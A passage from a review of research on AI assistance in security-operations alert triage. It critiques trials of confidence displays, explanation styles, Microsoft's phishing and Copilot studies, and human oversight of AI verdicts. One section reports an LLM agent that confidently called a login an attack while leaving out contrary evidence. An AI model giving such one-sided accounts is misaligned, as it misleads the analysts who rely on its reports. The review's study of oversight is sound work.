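Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tried to measure how much such a display would help. They trained two standard classifiers on a public intrusion dataset, assumed a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and compared three interfaces. With that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of 9.09%.

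| Interface | Rule for escalating an alert | Attacks missed (logistic regression / random forest) | False alarms (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Score of 50% or more | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | Score of 70% or more | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence with advice | Corrected score of 9.09% or more | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

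No people took part. Each "interface" is a rule, shown in the second column, that a program applied to every alert. The 70% rule reflects an assumption that analysts who see raw scores will escalate only when the score is high. The researchers have designed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but have not yet run it.

The simulation confirms the arithmetic. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% catches far more attacks but raises more false alarms, which is worthwhile when a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The simulation doesn't separate the effect of calibration from that of the lower threshold, because it didn't test raw scores with the 9% threshold. The paper also advises escalating uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold, but it defines "uncertain" as a score between 45% and 55%. Those alerts are already above 9%, so this safeguard has no effect.

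The results only partly support the paper's claim that showing raw confidence makes matters worse. It did for logistic regression, but for the random forest, the total cost was slightly lower with the 70% rule than with the label alone. The simulation cannot show whether analysts would keep following recommendations, hour after hour, to investigate alerts that are only 9% likely to be real threats.

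### Four styles of explanation

There is some evidence from people on how to present the reasons. Mona Rajhans, an engineering manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested four styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had each participant judge 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Every alert came with an AI recommendation and one of these:

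- a confidence bar on a continuous scale, with no "high" or "low" labels;
- written reasons, two or three sentences leading from an observation to a conclusion;
- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation (for example, that the alert would matter less if the source address were not on a list of known threats), sometimes with sliders to try other values;
- a confidence bar with written reasons one click away.

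| Style | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Bar plus written reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Combining the bar with written reasons gave the most correct answers. Counterfactuals came close, but participants rated them the most tiring. They also took the longest, though less than five seconds more per alert than the fastest style. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose.

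Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions, because 24 people judged four alerts per style. The scores therefore correspond to roughly 62, 68, 75 and 79 correct answers. Rajhans found no statistically significant difference between the top two styles and advises caution about the sample size. The reported significance of the overall result is also hard to reconcile with the design. One alert changes a participant's score for a style by 25 points, yet the published test statistic implies that scores varied by only about 9 points after removing average differences between people and between styles. Either accuracy was scored in a way the paper does not describe or the statistic is wrong, so the general pattern deserves more weight than the significance test.

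A larger problem is that every participant always had both an AI recommendation and some form of explanation. The study can rank the four explanation styles, but it can't show that analysts do better with any of them than with a recommendation alone or no AI at all. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right. If it was right 95% of the time, participants did worse than the AI even with the best style, but if it was right 60% of the time, they did better than the AI with all four.

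The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a rise from 54 to 78 means that participants reported more trust, not that their trust was better calibrated in the sense used above. To find out whether the trust was appropriate, a study would have to compare how often people accept right and wrong recommendations. Rajhans also calls the changes of mind with the combined style "justified", but the study counted any change after reading the explanation, including a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

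Some of Rajhans's advice to designers is sensible, such as saying plainly when the model has too little data. But Rajhans also proposes written reasons as the main style of explanation for junior analysts, which conflicts with the finding that they were the most likely to believe such reasons too readily.

### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

Participants in a laboratory study are shown the explanation, but in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) report what happened when analysts had to choose to look at it. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, added an explanation tool to software that a team of 11 analysts already used. A classifier judged whether files such as PDFs were malicious, and the tool listed the ten features that had most influenced each judgement, with a red or green bar for each.

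The researchers logged what the analysts did for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. Over the two periods, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events for further investigation. They opened an older explanation in two of the nine events before the change and the new one in two of the eight events after it.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that analysts made little use of the tool and that it did not improve the accuracy of their decisions. The logs support the first conclusion much better than the second. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, which they did on 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict, but nobody independently established whether either was right. The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, where any misses would be. The researchers sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire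 about trust, and one completed it.

The tool failed partly because it was in a collapsible menu in a separate program, away from the screen where analysts recorded their conclusions, and because some analysts had missed the training session. The main reason was that checking the classifier's reasoning was not part of their job. They had several other sources, including the suspicious file itself, that were quicker to read than a list with entries such as "pdf text keyword view". The tool also did not link a feature to the part of the file that had triggered it, so analysts who wanted to check had to find that part themselves.

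The three specialists who maintained the classifier were more interested, since finding its mistakes was their job. All three said the display was missing a confidence figure.

### When reasons are worth reading

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer, which fits these results. In a maze, for example, finding the way out takes time, but anyone can check a route drawn on the map by following it. For most tasks, they argue, no explanation makes verification easy.

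An explanation helps an analyst when checking it is clearly easier than solving the case alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers when the task was hard to do alone, and helped less when the explanation itself was hard to understand. People also relied less on the AI when they could earn more for a correct answer. An analyst can work the case alone, check the explanation or accept the verdict. Easy cases don't need an explanation, and a busy analyst will tend to skip one that is hard to follow and accept the verdict.

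The accountant's login at 02:10 shows how much the wording and the links matter.

| Reason on the screen | What checking it takes |
|---|---|
| "The connection came from a country where the company has no office" | Opening one login record |
| "The accountant has never logged in at night" | A search of past logins, or one click if the tool links to its results |
| "The behaviour resembles the use of a stolen password" | Repeating the whole investigation |

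The third reason sounds the most expert but is the least useful, which is consistent with what practitioners ask for. Hahn and colleagues' review of earlier research describes analysts who want short, actionable explanations that help them verify a verdict, and who find generic explanation techniques of little use under time pressure.

Giving operators facts they can check is not enough if the conclusion does not follow from them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several LLM agents argued over an alert about a successful mailbox login. One agent proposed, with a confidence of 0.95, that it was an attack, because one account had logged in seven times in three minutes, too fast for a person. Every fact was true, but a second agent, which saw the evidence without the first agent's reasoning, pointed out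 that there were no failed logins or outside connections and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. A third agent then correctly ruled the alert a false alarm.

An analyst who checked only the stated reasons would have confirmed them all and missed the evidence against the verdict, which the first agent had left out. Across 1,247 alerts from a simulated attack, the final agent overturned 31 proposals and was right each time. The system still got 19 alerts wrong, and each time the second agent had raised only a weak objection. An objection is therefore a good reason to check a verdict again, but a verdict can still be wrong when the objection is weak or absent.

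A display should also distinguish evidence that an alert is harmless from a search that found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues ran five simpler agent designs on the same alerts. One of them, which chooses each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of real attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Their own system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, in keeping with the 2% threshold. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best of the simpler designs missed 40.4%. No analysts took part, so the comparison did not measure their performance, and most of the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning.

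The assistant in *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives no verdict. It picks the data most relevant to an alert and shows the evidence for and against each possible type of attack. In a study of 13 people who were not SOC analysts, accuracy was 21.1% higher with the assistant than without it, and each alert took 24% less time. The Palo Alto Networks study has no such comparison with unaided work. However, the assistant changed both the data that participants saw and the way it was explained, so either change could account for the gain. The assistant had also learned from simulated analysts, not real ones, which data to pick.

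Experienced analysts might gain less from explanations. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies and found that experts in a field depend less on explanations of single cases, because they can often decide from the raw data. The Sandia analysts seem to have done this when they went to the file itself. The survey also found contradictory results. In some studies, showing people evidence against a recommendation increased their trust in the system, and in others it only added to their workload. Few of the 37 studies resemble a night shift in a SOC, so a team would have to test displays on its own analysts to learn which one they need, and include some cases where the system's verdict is wrong.

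## Trials that compare analysts with and without AI help

To find out whether analysts do better with an AI than without it, researchers have to randomly assign some analysts to use it and others to work without it. Microsoft has run several such trials of its own security products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran one with Dropzone AI, a company that sells an AI for investigating alerts. Only one of these trials, a Microsoft trial on phishing, included planted errors in the AI's verdicts, so it is the most useful for learning what happens when the AI is wrong.

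### A phishing trial with planted errors

Employees at a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent classifies each reported email as malicious or harmless and writes a short explanation. It follows the resolve-benign protocol, closing the reports it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the emails it flags.

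Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it on 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono, who works for Microsoft, assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) judged emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the AI's verdict and explanation, with the emails that the AI had flagged at the front of the queue.
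- The Blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not and could not change an answer afterwards. For each email, they had screenshots of it and of the pages it linked to, its underlying text, and disarmed copies of its attachments. The emails came from a random sample of 93 emails reported by Microsoft employees. Experts judged 11 of the 93 malicious and the rest harmless.

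The AI had classified all 93 correctly, which left Bono with no mistakes to study. To make a miss, Bono took a malicious email, changed the AI's verdict to "not malicious" and swapped in an explanation from a harmless email of the same kind. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation that the AI had written for a real one. Bono made ten misses and, by the reverse method, five false alarms, and checked that no detail in a borrowed explanation obviously contradicted the email. Every analyst's queue then had the same mix:

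| | AI verdict: malicious | AI verdict: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless email | 1 | 19 |

In these queues the AI's precision and recall were both 80%, which Bono says closely matches Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that the AI's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time.

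The 80% figure deserves more weight than the perfect score on the 93 emails, because an AI that catches 80% of malicious emails would still catch all 11 in such a sample about 9% of the time. Yet the trial's most quotable results assume that the AI is always right.

### Better precision, but not better recall

Bono scored the analysts as if they had worked under the resolve-benign protocol, using the Aware group's decisions on flagged emails and the AI's own verdict on the rest. The summary measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

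F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| | Control group | With an AI that is always right | With an AI at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With an AI that is always right, precision has to be 1.00 because no harmless email reaches an analyst. With the 80% AI, the whole gain in F1 comes from fewer false alarms. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it can rise substantially while the SOC catches no more attacks, or even fewer.

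Recall fell from 0.79 to 0.70. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates a fall of 4 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.497). The adjustment matters because the Aware group had fewer of the least experienced analysts, who caught more of the malicious emails, perhaps because they handle reported phishing every day. Bono concludes that productivity rose with no loss of protection. But with a *p*-value that high, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 8. The trial was too small to answer one of its own research questions, which was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either side of manual work.

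The table is unfair to the AI in one respect. The control group's precision of 0.42 comes from queues in which one email in five was malicious, compared with about one in eight in the sample of reported mail. At the lower rate, analysts who wrongly flag 35% of harmless emails, as the control group did, would have a precision of about 0.23.

### Where the speed came from

Bono measured speed as the number of malicious emails analysts correctly identified per minute of their time. The gain from AI help depends on how accurate the AI is and how much of the mail is malicious.

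| AI's precision and recall | Share of mail that is malicious | Attacks found per analyst minute, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times |

If the internal measurements are right, the 5.0 figure is the best guide to what a company like Microsoft could expect. Most of the gain comes from reading less mail. Bono applied the resolve-benign protocol to the Blind group, whose analysts never saw a verdict, and found that this group achieved 78–87% of the gain, depending on the scenario. The verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest.

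In the abstract, Bono attributes this gain to how the AI prioritised the queue, but the order alone saves no time if analysts still read every email. The Aware group took 50.5 minutes over its 25 emails and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper gives these totals in seconds, but they fit the times per email only if all of them are in minutes.) The Aware group did divide its time differently, spending 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, against 1.9 in the control group, and 1.8 minutes on each harmless one, against 2.4.

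### When analysts saw a wrong verdict

Bono also compared how the two groups judged the same kinds of email.

| Email and AI verdict | Analysts' error | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI right | Judged it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, AI wrongly cleared it | Judged it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI right | Judged it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI wrongly flagged it | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |

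When the AI wrongly cleared an attack, about 26 of the 56 Aware analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group. Trusting the AI also helped the Aware group flag far fewer of the harmless emails that it had cleared.

Bono's trial had too few judgements to show whether a wrong "malicious" verdict from the AI makes analysts more likely to accept a false alarm, because each analyst saw only one. Over half of the Aware group accepted it, but they were not significantly more likely to do so than the control group, and Bono concludes from this that analysts did not rubber-stamp the AI's verdicts. The true effect of the verdict could plausibly be anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 25-point rise.

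The payment scheme may partly explain the result on wrongly cleared attacks. Analysts scored four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one, and the fastest and most accurate tenth earned $85, against $35 for most participants. Under this scoring, calling an email malicious raises an analyst's expected score only if the chance that it is malicious is above 20%. The Aware analysts knew that just 5% of the cleared emails were malicious, so it made sense for them to accept the verdict unless the email looked quite suspicious. An analyst who applied the 2% threshold from the previous section would flag every cleared email.

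The email's position may also have mattered. In the Aware group's queue, the wrongly cleared attack came somewhere after the fifth email, among 19 harmless ones, when analysts may have relaxed. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of position from that of the wrong verdict, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Should anyone read the mail that the AI clears?

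Bono argues that analysts gain little protection by reading mail the AI has cleared, because they will probably agree with the AI. The trial's figures can be used to test this claim.

Suppose the AI flags 80% of malicious emails. If analysts read only flagged mail, they confirm 88% of the attacks in it, so the SOC catches 0.8 × 0.88 = 70% of all attacks. If they also read the cleared mail, with the verdict visible, they find 54% of the attacks that the AI missed. The total is then 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 81%. The control group, with no AI, caught 79%. (The control group's error rates in the table above imply 82%, so reading everything with the verdict visible is about as good as having no AI, and not clearly better.)

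Reading cleared mail therefore adds 11 percentage points to recall and prevents more than a third of the misses that the resolve-benign protocol would allow. If analysts didn't read cleared mail, the AI's recall would have to be about 90% for them to match unaided analysts, because 0.9 × 0.88 = 79%.

Those figures are shares of attacks, and a SOC manager also has to consider analyst time. The next table applies the trial's error rates and times to 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, close to the rate in Microsoft's sample. The AI has 80% precision and recall, so it flags 96 malicious emails and 24 harmless ones and clears 24 malicious emails and 856 harmless ones.

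| Who decides | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 96 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts read flagged mail only | 84 | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| Analysts read all mail and see the verdicts | 97 | 23 | 133 | 32 |
| Analysts read all mail without AI | 95 | 25 | 308 | 39 |
| Analysts see verdicts on flagged mail but not on cleared mail | 104 | 16 | 313 | 40 |

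Reading the cleared mail with the verdicts visible catches 13 more attacks, raises 120 more false alarms and takes about 27 hours. That is about two hours per extra attack, compared with under four minutes per attack found in flagged mail. Bono is right that reading cleared mail is a much worse use of an analyst's time.

Finding an extra attack takes longer as malicious emails become rarer. It takes a little over an hour at the trial's rate of 20%, and nearly 14 hours at 2%.

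Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm a missed phishing email does. If each false alarm takes an hour to deal with, false alarms add about nine hours of work for each extra attack caught at the 12% rate. Reading the cleared mail is then worthwhile if a miss does harm equivalent to more than about 11 hours of work. At the 2% rate, the threshold is about 77 hours. The employee who reported an email may not have been fooled by it, which lowers the likely harm, but colleagues may have received the same email and clicked on it. A company that has lost money to a stolen password will reasonably put the harm of a miss higher than Bono's conclusion implies.

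In the last row of the table, analysts judge cleared emails without knowing what the AI decided. This catches the most attacks, but it takes as long as having no AI and raises 180 more false alarms than showing the verdicts. On these figures, hiding the verdict is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 26 times as much harm as a false alarm. The row's figures also depend on analysts judging the cleared emails as the control group judged its mixed queue, and they might not if they knew that an AI had already cleared them all. A SOC could instead mix a random sample of cleared emails into the ordinary queue, which would take far less time.

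The comparison with the AI alone gives less support to human review as a safeguard. In five hours of work, analysts who reviewed the flagged mail removed 11 false alarms but also dismissed 12 real attacks. The SOC would have done slightly better to act on every flag, unless a false alarm does more harm than a miss. The model by Aljumaily and colleagues gives the same result.

This is a strong case for putting analysts on the loop when an action is easy to undo, such as moving an email out of people's inboxes, but it rests on Microsoft's own estimate of its AI's accuracy. The analysts were also unfamiliar with the company and could not ask the recipient about an email or search for other copies of it. The trial did not measure what else an analyst in a real SOC might learn after opening a flagged email, such as who else received it and who typed in a password.

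Bono made the planted misses from emails that the AI had recognised as malicious, and the emails a real AI misses are probably harder to spot. Analysts might catch fewer than 54% of those. If so, reading cleared mail and keeping analysts who can work without the AI would both help less than the table suggests.

### The Security Copilot trials

Microsoft's earlier trials tested a general assistant, now called Security Copilot, on a wider range of work. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports on 149 security novices recruited in October 2023 and 147 professionals recruited over the following winter. All investigated two simulated attacks in Microsoft's Defender software, one by a ransomware group and one by fraudsters who had taken over a mailbox. A random half also had Copilot. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, worth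 15 points in total, about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of the incident.

| | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score (out of 15) | 9.07 | 9.74 | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 4.67 | 6.95 | 5.89 | 10.61 |

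Novices gained much more from Copilot than professionals did. Novices with Copilot scored slightly higher than professionals without it, but the scores are a limited measure of an analyst's skill. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched what Copilot does, and that finding out what needs investigating is a harder problem. The professionals also worked without the other tools they normally use.

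The summary scores are the weakest evidence. Participants could paste in Copilot's summary, so the scores partly measure Copilot's writing. An LLM marked the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each one contained, and it was not instructed to look for unsupported claims. Invented details would therefore not lower a summary's score. That is a serious gap, given the fabricated address in the South Florida study.

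After statistical adjustment for accuracy, Copilot users also finished sooner overall, professionals by about 23% and novices by about 26%. On the response questions, however, professionals took 26% longer with Copilot. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to Copilot often needing more than 20 seconds to open, a long delay on such a short task. Microsoft may well have fixed that since, but an analyst with a quick question loses time with any slow assistant.

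Novices who used Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it finished only about five minutes later. The true saving may have been more than five minutes, because some of the unaided novices gave up and guessed. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about analysts' own estimates of how much time an AI saves them, including the South Florida estimates reported by Banstola and colleagues.

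A later Microsoft trial had similar results with IT administrators. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, had 181 freelancers from Upwork work on simulated login problems and device settings. Those with Copilot scored 6.97 out of 11 on average, against 5.18 for those without it, and took about 30% less time. The gain was largest on questions with written answers, which required participants to combine facts from several places. Copilot users included about two and a half times as many relevant facts in these answers, which an LLM again marked by counting key facts. The gain on ordinary multiple-choice questions was small and not statistically significant.

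The control group could use any tool except Copilot, and a quarter of its members said they had used another AI, mostly ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured what Copilot adds to the tools people already have, which is closer to the choice a manager faces than a comparison with no AI would be. But the participants did IT administration rather than investigating attacks, and half of them had less than a year's experience managing devices.

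None of these trials planted wrong answers in Copilot's output or reported how often it was wrong. If it was usually right, participants could score well by copying it, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would cope with a mistake.

### The Dropzone trial

The Cloud Security Alliance's trial took place in July and August 2025. According to the announcement of its results (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), 148 people with varying SOC experience were randomly assigned to use Dropzone AI or work by hand. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, though the Alliance states that the company had no influence on the content.

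Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to a company's cloud storage and one about failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords. The group without the AI used established products from Amazon and Microsoft. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that investigations were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate with the AI.

Accuracy here means judging correctly whether the alert needed further action, and the Alliance's published figures for it conflict. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives 97% with the AI against 68% by hand on the storage alert, and 85% against 63% on the login alert. The "22–29%" is therefore a difference in percentage points, and the announcement assigns the two figures to the wrong alerts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, a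 news story about the full report, gives the manual group 86% and 81%. Those figures reduce the AI's advantage to 11 and 4 points, and a 4-point gap between groups of about 74 people could easily be due to chance. The claim about speed is the same in all four accounts.

It is also uncertain whether the AI was ever wrong, as none of the four accounts mentions a wrong verdict. The story quotes the report as saying that the study dealt with investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If both alerts needed action and the AI was right about them, participants could have scored perfectly by always agreeing with it or by escalating everything without reading it, and the scores could not distinguish good judgement from either habit. Still, some participants who had the AI gave wrong answers, including 15% on the login alert, so not everyone simply agreed with a correct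 verdict.

The Alliance presents the trial as evidence that AI protects analysts from fatigue. It scored each investigation against seven expected steps, and from the first alert to the second the score fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the AI group. However, two alerts are much less work than a full shift. The alerts were also different, and if the login alert was harder to document, scores would have fallen even without fatigue. The announcement states that the AI group maintained or slightly increased its level of detail, but the AI group's written conclusions became 14% shorter, compared with 20% for the manual group.

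Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6–3.7 out of 4, according to Virtualization Review, which takes this as a sign that the AI did not create false assurance. It could just as well mean that the unaided analysts were overconfident, since they were wrong more often.

### Organisations that adopted AI

Laboratory trials last an hour or two and use simulated or borrowed work. Microsoft's researchers have also studied organisations that started using generative AI (AI that writes text) in their real security work. These studies are not randomised, because the organisations chose to adopt it.

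Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that had adopted the AI with 88 similar ones that had not. Adoption was associated with a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve a security incident. That figure is for the third month only, and its *p*-value of 0.0487 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold. An organisation that buys an AI tool may also be hiring analysts or reorganising its SOC at the same time, and matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't draw a causal conclusion.

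Time to resolution is also an ambiguous measure of quality. An analyst who closes real attacks as harmless will resolve incidents very quickly.

A follow-up study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring errors. One of its four measures was how often a SOC reopens a closed incident, which often means that the first verdict was wrong or that the attacker was still there. Adopters had 68% fewer reopened incidents in the filtered data, but only 19% fewer without the filtering, and that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.137). Reopening also reveals only the mistakes that somebody later notices. If analysts trusted the AI's verdicts so much that they stopped rechecking closed cases, reopenings would fall while misses rose.

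The other measures in the follow-up were the number of alerts per incident, the time needed to classify alerts about leaks of confidential data, and the time needed to resolve conflicting device settings. All improved, but none measures whether analysts made better decisions.

In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) considered the evidence from live operations too uncertain to settle whether a SOC should buy an LLM, so they built an economic model. They simulated a SOC many times, varying their assumptions about its workload and the LLM's price and accuracy. Most combinations lost money. The profitable ones used highly accurate models over the internet, with little up-front spending and little uncertainty about the model's performance. Running a model on the SOC's own hardware cost more than it saved at typical alert volumes.

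Savings in the simulation depended mainly on how much work the LLM could finish without a person. With the most accurate models, a SOC could justify an up-front investment of about 10% of its yearly running costs. This rose to 80–90% if the LLM worked fully autonomously, but only to 20% if redoing its mistakes cost nothing.

However, the model assumes that analysts catch and redo whatever the LLM gets wrong, so the finished work is as good as before. It includes no penalty for a missed attack. The phishing trial found a similar pattern, with most of the speed gain coming from emails that nobody read, but it also showed that attacks can get through in the unread mail.

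### The studies side by side

| Study | Who ran or supported it | Participants and task | Main result with AI | AI errors tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Microsoft, which sells the AI | 167 analysts, reported phishing emails | F1 up from 0.53 to 0.77 at 80% AI accuracy, recall no better | Yes, planted |
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | Microsoft | 147 professionals, two simulated attacks | 7% higher score, about 23% faster | No |
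| Edelman and colleagues, novices | Microsoft | 149 novices, the same attacks | 35% higher score, about 26% faster | No |
| Bono and Xu | Microsoft | 181 IT administrators, login and device problems | 35% higher score, about 30% faster | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Industry body, supported by Dropzone AI | 148 people, two simulated alerts | 45–61% faster, 22–29 points more accurate (figures conflict) | None mentioned |
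| Bono and colleagues, 2024 | Microsoft | 89 adopting organisations and 88 others, real incidents | 30% shorter time to resolution, not randomised | No |
| Bono and colleagues, 2025 | Microsoft | Adopting organisations, real incidents | 68% fewer reopened incidents, or 19% without data filtering, not randomised | No |

A company with a product to sell ran or supported every study in the table. Microsoft's researchers published some results unfavourable to its products, such as the slower response task and the missed phishing emails, which is some reason to trust their other results. Bias in the choice of tasks is harder to check, and a company will naturally test its AI on the work it was built for.

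None of the other studies described earlier randomly assigned SOC analysts to work with or without AI. Banstola and colleagues did not randomise, Rajhans's study had no group without AI, and the small ContextBuddy study did not include SOC analysts.

Sample size is part of the difficulty. The phishing trial could detect that analysts missed more attacks after a wrong verdict because the gap was 29 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in recall from 79% to 74%, a trial would need about 1,100 judgements of real attacks in each group, or roughly 225 analysts per group if each saw five attacks. Bono's groups had between 52 and 59 analysts. Trials can detect speed gains of 20% or more with far fewer people, which helps explain why they report much more about speed than about misses.

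## Operators who accept wrong advice, and ways to prevent it

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared, while analysts without an AI missed 17%. Few other studies have looked for this effect in cyber defence. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras note that there is still little research on trust based in security operations. Most of what researchers know about why people accept wrong advice comes from aviation, medicine and experiments with members of the public.

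### Acting on wrong advice and overlooking what nobody flagged

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, attributes automation bias partly to mental shortcuts and partly to users' belief that the system's judgement is better than their own. The bias leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the system did not flag them (errors of omission).

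This distinction is not the same as the one between false alarms and misses.

| What the tool does | What the operator does | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels an accountant's real login an attack | Suspends the account | Commission | False alarm |
| Labels an intruder's login harmless | Closes the alert | Commission | Miss |
| Suspends one stolen account and raises nothing about another | Assumes the attack is over | Omission | Miss |

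The middle row is a borderline case, because a "harmless" label is advice that also gives the operator a reason not to look. Still, showing the operator a wrong verdict gives them something to question, unlike showing nothing.

Operators in the loop mostly risk errors of commission, because each decision comes with a recommendation, while operators on the loop mostly risk errors of omission, because they see only what the tool reports. Analysts can make both errors under a resolve-benign protocol, because they may accept a wrong flag and they never see attacks that the AI has closed as benign.

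People can also rely on a system too little, which human factors researchers call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. An analyst who has learned to dismiss an LLM's nightly warnings about backups would probably also dismiss its warning about a real data theft timed to coincide with a backup.

Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

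For *Cry Wolf*, Roden (2020) built a web application for studying how false alarms affect security analysts. It includes 73 true and false alarms based on "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. Roden used it to test whether the rate of false alarms affects how well people tell true alarms from false ones. Roden then used the results to assess the alarms as test questions, and many separated strong participants from weak ones.

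### Why supervising is harder than it looks

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they think people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An operator who takes over needs to know what has been going on and how to do the job by hand, and automation takes away practice in both. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

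In "The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation" (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants do a car navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. How much understanding participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept beforehand.

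These effects have counterparts in a SOC.

| Effect | Operator in the loop | Operator on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention drops | Approves each proposal out of habit | Stops reading notices of automatic actions |
| The picture of events goes stale | Knows the AI's summary but not which logs it searched | Has to work out what the tool did overnight before changing anything |
| Skills fade | Can still judge evidence but gets slower at finding it | Loses practice in both |

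Attention and understanding probably suffer more on the loop, where an operator may go hours without making a decision. Both arrangements can erode operators' skills. They can also keep junior analysts from developing those skills, since junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by doing triage. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. A SOC that gives all its triage to an AI may face the same problem when its current senior analysts leave.

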